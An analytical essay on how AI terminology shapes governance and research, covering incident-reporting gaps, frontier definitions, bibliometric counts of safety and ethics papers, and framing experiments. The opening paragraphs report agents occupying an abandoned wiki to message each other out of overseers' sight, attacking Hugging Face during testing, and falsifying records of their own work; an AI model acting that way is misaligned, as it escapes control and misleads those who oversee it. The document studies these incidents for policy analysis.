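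In another incident, in the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. OpenAI did file a report with the Commission, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code of practice gives providers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Agents that occupy an abandoned website and steal nothing don't clearly fit either category. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, so a rule that relies on the provider to notice first would not have helped much.

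SB 53's description of the danger comes closest. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the dangerous conduct it lists includes cyberattacks with "no meaningful human oversight" and evading the developer's control. The agents carried out such a cyberattack and arguably evaded their developer's control. But the attack fell far short of the number of casualties or amount of damage the law requires for a catastrophic risk.

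The law's reporting rules have a similar gap. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count without any injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Lawyers could disagree about whether this demonstrates a materially greater risk. The question matters only if OpenAI used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the models, since otherwise they are not frontier models under the law.

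So California's lawyers had the right words for the event in a new statute, but the heading of their complaint cites the laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are far older than any AI law. These laws do not require the state to define a model, a system or an agent, only to show that a business endangered or misled the public. However, they work only after the fact, and Boone reports that the attorney general wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices and take away the profits from them.

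Küsters recommends that the Commission set out how companies should report serious incidents during testing before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on commercial ones. Such guidance would close the gap without a new word for AI, because what is missing is a rule covering the period before release. The term "agent" was in everyday use by 2026, but adding it to Article 55 would not have changed how the article applied to a model that had not reached the market.

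### Permissions as part of the frontier

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published a report that defines "frontier AI" to include agents as well as the most capable models, along with groups of interacting agents and robots built on them. The definition sets no threshold for parameters or training compute. Its boundary moves with technical progress and with "tools, permissions and operating environments".

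Under this definition, a model could become frontier AI when somebody gives it access to a power station's controls, with no further training. The definition fits the events of July better than a count of operations does, but it makes the category much harder to administer, because a developer can estimate compute before training starts but can't know which permissions a customer will grant two years later. The conference's definition is for a report, not a statute, so nobody has yet had to decide a case with it.

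The report suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. It also assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements on indicators such as the capacity to limit permissions and control deployment, or a mechanism for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report did not cover military systems, where permissions matter at least as much.

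## What publication counts and wording experiments show

No document records what researchers were paying attention to, so the nearest substitute is to count what they published. *Whose Safety?*, which Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, does this for 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025.

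A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as safety, ethics, reliability (robustness, uncertainty and explanation) or other machine learning. A second pass removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. That left 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the year's total, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7% of the total throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

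The number of safety papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Yearly counts can't show whether the name "frontier AI" contributed to this rise, because three possible causes came within eight months of each other: OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the open letter calling for a pause in March 2023, and the white paper on "frontier AI" in July 2023. Researchers presumably wrote most papers for the 2024 conferences after all three.

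### How definitions affect the count

Silva also recorded whether each abstract mentioned harm to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. Such mentions appeared in 11.3% of safety abstracts and 77.8% of ethics abstracts. The safety figure hardly changed while the field grew more than thirtyfold. Silva argues that a field claiming to protect humanity has left out harm to Black people in particular, and collected the counts to test that argument.

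The result follows partly from Silva's definitions. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Silva chose this narrow sense because companies use it in the frameworks that govern when they must act. Research on discrimination counted as ethics, as did research on social bias in language models unless a paper treated the bias mainly as a frontier safety problem.

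The rule for recording harm matters as much. An abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk, or only "harmful content", did not count as mentioning harm to people. A paper about stopping a model from helping somebody make a deadly pathogen could therefore be counted among the 89% that don't mention such harm. The gap between the two fields is probably real, but a rule that included such papers would make it smaller.

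Silva acknowledges the problem and offers some measures that don't depend on the classes. In one of them, only three of the 254 papers in which race was a central or substantial topic described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several of the others found that methods developers use to make models safer, such as toxicity filters and alignment training, harmed speakers of African American English, and described this as an ethical problem.

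This is better evidence about names than the 11% figure. Research on a side effect of safety training gets a different label from research on the training itself, and often a different audience. The machine learning and language conferences published 97% of the safety papers, while three small ethics conferences published 55% of the papers on race. A researcher who works on alignment training and follows only the larger conferences could easily miss much of the work on race. The label may not be the cause, though, because people who study race may prefer conferences whose reviewers know the subject.

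Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted many of the same papers differently from Silva in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, using a broader idea of safety that includes robustness. Silva's collection contains 1,882 of the papers they called safety. Silva's model classed only 27% of these as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as other machine learning and 10% as ethics. The two classifications agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics.

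So the two studies largely agree about what counts as ethics but not about what counts as safety. Under the broader definition, the rise from 0.5% to 6.4% would probably look less steep, because researchers were already publishing a good deal on robustness in 2020. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed distributional shift as a safety problem in 2016. Much of the work on distributional shift would now count as reliability in Silva's scheme, even though the work itself is the same.

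### A smaller share of a larger field

"Agent foundations", the theoretical study of how idealised agents reason and choose, descends from the older picture of the reward-driven agent. In Silva's data, its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. This apparent collapse might be due to a change of vocabulary from "agent" to "model".

The number of agent foundations papers stayed roughly the same, at about 6 in 2020 (17.6% of 34) and about 8 in 2025 (0.6% of 1,282). Their share fell because the total grew. With so few papers in 2020, two more or two fewer would have moved the share by about six percentage points, and Silva marks that year's shares as unstable. Agent foundations did decline as a proportion of all the papers the conferences accepted, from about 0.09% to 0.04%.

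Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also lost share. Interpretability and monitoring together fell from 56% of safety papers to 33%, but those shares work out to an increase from about 19 papers to more than 400, so attention to them grew. A falling share can mean that people left a subject, that newcomers chose other subjects, or only that a neighbouring subject grew faster, and the number of papers is needed to tell which.

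Surprisingly few safety papers focus on the risks that frontier laws and frameworks list. Silva found only 28, or 1.3% of the total, that were mainly about controlling uncooperative models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72%.

The count found 28 conference papers in six years on the dangers on those lists, fewer than one would expect if the word "frontier" had drawn conference researchers towards them. But it leaves out preprints, workshops, journals and company reports. Companies and testing organisations often publish dangerous-capability tests in their own reports, so conference papers are a poor guide to this subject. Some relevant papers may also have been counted in other categories. For example, a study of how to trick a model into helping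 with a cyberattack could have been classed as red-teaming.

### Two communities and two vocabularies

Roytburg and Miller wanted to know whether safety and ethics researchers work together. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and compared each title and abstract with 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms. They labeled papers that matched only one list pure safety or pure ethics, and 9.5% were mixed. They labeled each researcher the same way, based on all of that person's papers.

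Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people with the same label, safety or ethics. Chains of co-authors connected a safety author to an ethics author within five steps in only 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

Their conclusion that contact between the two communities depends on a few people is weakly supported. They report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the communities, but the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some researchers have far more co-authors than others, which is true of any field.

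Because the labels came from keywords, the study shows most directly that people who use different words tend not to write papers together. The words may have kept them apart, but it is at least as likely that different training, funders and conferences shaped both whom they worked with and which words they used. The split is also incomplete, since just over half of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists.

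Roytburg and Miller point out that the two vocabularies cover some of the same problems. Ethics researchers who study "transparency" and safety researchers who study "interpretability" are both trying to understand opaque models. "Accountability" and "scalable oversight" both concern how people can supervise complex systems. Critics of the name "foundation model" had feared that renaming would split a literature in this way. Citations would test for such a split better than co-authorship. Researchers could count, for example, how often interpretability papers cite older transparency papers about the same kind of model.

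### Before release and after it

Research can also be divided by whether it concerns a product before or after its release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. The companies' safety research mostly concerned aligning and testing models before release, and research on ethics and bias had become largely the work of universities.

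They also searched titles and abstracts for areas where products already in use might do serious harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. After they adjusted for shared authorship, only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers mentioned any of them. About 22 papers concerned effects on users' behaviour, a group that included sycophancy, and none dealt with addiction or emotional attachment. The sample ends one month before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

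These figures also depend on search terms. Strauss and colleagues list "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician" as their terms for medicine, so their search could miss a paper about giving patients bad advice. They added the search for sycophancy and persuasion because the language model that sorted the papers had put several papers on those topics under alignment.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that locates risk in the model itself. A more practical reason they give is that only the companies can see the records of how people use their products. University researchers can't study those records without access, whatever the subject is called. This explains the universities' 6% fairly well but not the companies' 4%, since the companies have the data, though they may have studied it and kept the results private.

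"Pre-deployment" covers everything up to release, including post-training, though it is easy to confuse with "pretraining". AI systems can do harm during this period, as in July 2026, when agents that were still taking part in a company's own tests attacked Hugging Face. Somebody who thinks mainly in terms of deployment may miss this risk, because they will worry about what customers do with a product and tend to regard the period before release as safe.

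### Counting by stage of training

None of these three studies sorts papers by training stage, so they can't show how much alignment research dealt with pretraining and how much with post-training. Their categories would also make this hard to find out, because they reflect the habit of treating alignment as a late stage of training. Silva's list of 19 safety topics includes "alignment training", with 398 papers, but nothing for the selection of pretraining data. Strauss and colleagues define alignment in a footnote as covering "post-training" interventions, such as fine-tuning and learning from human feedback. A study like Korbak's, which built preferences into pretraining, has no obvious place in that definition.

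Citations give a rough idea of the influence of post-training. According to Strauss and colleagues, the InstructGPT paper had about 13,000 citations by spring 2025 but was accidentally left out of their data. The 64 OpenAI papers they did count had 17,709 citations between them, so including it would have increased the company's total by almost three quarters.

InstructGPT's citation count can't measure attention to alignment, because people also cite the paper when they use its method to build a better chatbot. A comparison with Korbak's paper would have to count citations at the same age, since InstructGPT came out almost a year earlier. It would also have to separate papers that used each method from those that only mentioned it. Even then, citation counts couldn't isolate the effect of the words, because a large gap could also arise from post-training being cheaper and working on models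 people already had.

### Where official definitions came from

Definitions are easier to trace than attention, because people who copy a definition often say so. Sun and colleagues reviewed official documents and academic papers and found 83 definitions of "AI system" and closely related terms, compared with 43 of "AI model". They attribute the difference to regulators' long focus on systems. Many of the 83 are adaptations of one another, so the total overstates how many were developed independently.

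Most official definitions of AI descend from Russell and Norvig's textbook through the OECD. In 2019 the OECD's expert group adapted the account of an agent in the book's 2009 edition. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) referred to the OECD's work in its 2022 standard on AI terms, and the American standards agency NIST adapted its 2023 definition from those of the OECD and ISO. The European Commission also started from the OECD's version. Where the OECD and EU definitions agree, it is because each influenced the other. In 2024 the OECD revised its definition, partly to fit the laws that the EU and others were preparing, while the EU's final text moved towards the OECD's new wording.

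During these revisions the word "model" changed meaning. In the textbook, a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works. A household robot might use one to predict that food in a closed fridge is spoiling. The model only predicts, and another part of the agent decides what to do about the food.

In 2019 the OECD still used "model" to mean a representation of the environment, and it had a separate term, "operational logic", for the part that turns inputs into outputs. In 2022 it replaced "operational logic" with "AI model" in its diagram, although the text still described a model as a representation of the environment. By 2024 its definition of "AI model" included any function from inputs to outputs, even the policy that chooses an agent's actions. The term had come to mean roughly what the textbook calls the agent function, the rule that determines an agent's behaviour.

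Sun and colleagues think the change in meaning followed the technology. The OECD had to account for systems that act without a separate picture of the world, and it broadened the meaning of "model" to do so. But the older meaning may still mislead readers who think of a model as a kind of map. They will look for danger in whatever uses the map, although the model in a modern assistant makes most of the decisions itself.

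This history shows that official definitions often agree because they were copied, and it helps to explain their style. The OECD's wording, which refers to inputs, outputs and objectives, resembles the technical definitions that Krafft and colleagues found among researchers, so legislators who borrowed it also got a functional definition. The history is much weaker evidence about which risks officials noticed, because an official can copy a definition into a law without changing their view of which risks matter.

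### Changing only the label

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested whether a word by itself changes what people think. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, they changed only the word. Their participants were members of the public, most of them British.

In their first experiment, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, including "computer", "algorithm", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 14% in how controllable it seemed, and 11% in how complex it seemed. On a scale from 1 to 5, "computer" scored 4.22 for controllability and "artificial intelligence" scored 3.52.

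Those are large effects, but the participants had only the word to judge by. Computers are more familiar than AI, so the different ratings mostly show that people knew what the words mean. The term made no significant difference when the same participants judged whether the system would do better or worse than a person at 13 tasks, such as forecasting the weather or diagnosing mental illness.

The second experiment is more informative because the participants also read a description. All 622 read about a decision at work, either assigning a factory worker to check a machine or evaluating a call-centre employee from recordings. Within each scenario, only the name of the decision-maker varied. Participants rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

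| Name of the decision-maker | Trust in evaluating the employee | Trust in assigning the check |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |

People trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence" to evaluate an employee. The difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for a change of label. Some of the effect may come from the word "sophisticated", which is a compliment.

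However, the same label produced the lowest trust when the task was assigning the check, so no name was consistently more reassuring than another. The task affected trust more than the name did. Trust in "artificial intelligence" rose by 2.46 points when it assigned a check instead of judging a person, about twice the largest difference between two labels for software. The label did not significantly affect ratings of whether the procedure was just.

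Langer and colleagues partly repeated an earlier study that had used the word "algorithm" and found no significant difference in trust between software and a manager for assigning work. They got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but participants trusted the software less than the manager when it was described as an "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" or by either of two other terms. They conclude that two research teams could reach conflicting conclusions about public trust because they had described the same system in different words.

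### "Tool" and "agent" in experiments

Other experiments have tested whether people blame software more when it sounds like an agent. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) starts from an algorithm-generated portrait that Christie's sold in 2018 for $432,500. Christie's had announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". The money went to the art collective that had selected and printed the image, while a programmer whose code the collective apparently adapted received nothing.

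About 320 people read how an AI had helped to make a work of art. One version described the AI as a tool that an artist used, and the other described it as an artist in its own right. The second version led people to assign more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The differences were modest, at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if the two groups were of equal size.

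Here, calling the system an agent shifted responsibility from the person who used it towards the person who developed it, so a developer in court might prefer the word "tool". This result runs counter to the fear that talk of agents lets companies escape blame.

The second experiment's results partly conflict with the first's. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes a test on 122 students at the University of South Carolina. They read about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, after which one person died. In one version Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the treatment, while in the other the recommendation "was generated by" Dr. A.I. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, its maker and the patients were.

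The average ratings barely differed. The AI got 50 with the agent wording and 49 with the other, and the company got 72 and 69. Effects appeared only in a statistical model that included students' self-reported experience with AI. In that model, only students with little experience blamed the AI more when the text presented it as an agent. The agent wording also lowered the company's share of the blame, more strongly among experienced students.

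This is weak evidence because the study had 122 participants, the ratings were skewed, and the effects disappear from the averages. If the last result is correct, it contradicts the assumption that knowledge protects people from loaded language. It also conflicts with the art experiment's result on whether developers benefit from the word "agent". The difference may be due to the stories. In the art experiment, readers could shift blame from a user to a developer, but the chatbot story had no professional user between the company and the patients.

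Epstein and colleagues rewrote the whole description, and the chatbot experiment changed the grammar of several sentences. Both experiments therefore tested a way of talking about AI that includes more than the noun.

### From the public to experts and legislators

The participants in these experiments were members of the public or students who had just read a few lines. An engineer reading "foundation model" already knows how such a model works, and a legislator's staff will read the definition and hear from lobbyists who want it changed. Both have months to notice that a word is misleading. The French presidency of the EU Council kept Slovenia's name for general-purpose systems but reversed the rule within half a year.

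Two studies of workplace robots by Kopp and colleagues, cited in the chatbot paper, provide a little evidence on expertise. Factory workers thought a robot more humanlike when its description gave it a name and said that it waited patiently. Technology students did not, although the two studies used somewhat different methods. The "experienced" students in the chatbot experiment were only the more experienced members of a group whose median self-rating was 10 out of 100, so we can learn almost nothing from them about people who build AI.

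Experts may also be more exposed to these names than the participants were. A researcher hears "pretraining" every day for years, applies for grants under headings somebody else chose, and submits papers to conferences that sort them by topic. Reading a term once in an online survey can't reproduce that exposure. Legislators answer to voters, so a word that makes the public uneasy could influence laws indirectly.

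A larger difficulty is that the experiments measured trust, fairness, credit and blame, but not which risks came to mind or which part of a system people would examine first. Someone could trust "artificial intelligence" less than a "statistical model" and still worry about the same failures.

The experiment in which alignment researchers divide a budget between two stages of training would measure attention directly. It would be better with four groups than with two. Each group would read a different description, calling the first stage either "pretraining" or "the first stage" and the second either "alignment" or "the second stage". Comparing the groups would show which of the two words, if either, changed how the researchers divided the budget.

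If the share that researchers give to the later stage typically varies by 20 percentage points from person to person, about 500 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of either word. That is fewer than Langer and colleagues recruited, though alignment researchers are much harder to find than members of the public. A clear effect would show that word choice can affect where research money goes. If the experiment found no effect, years of using one word could still have influenced researchers in a way that reading another word once doesn't undo.
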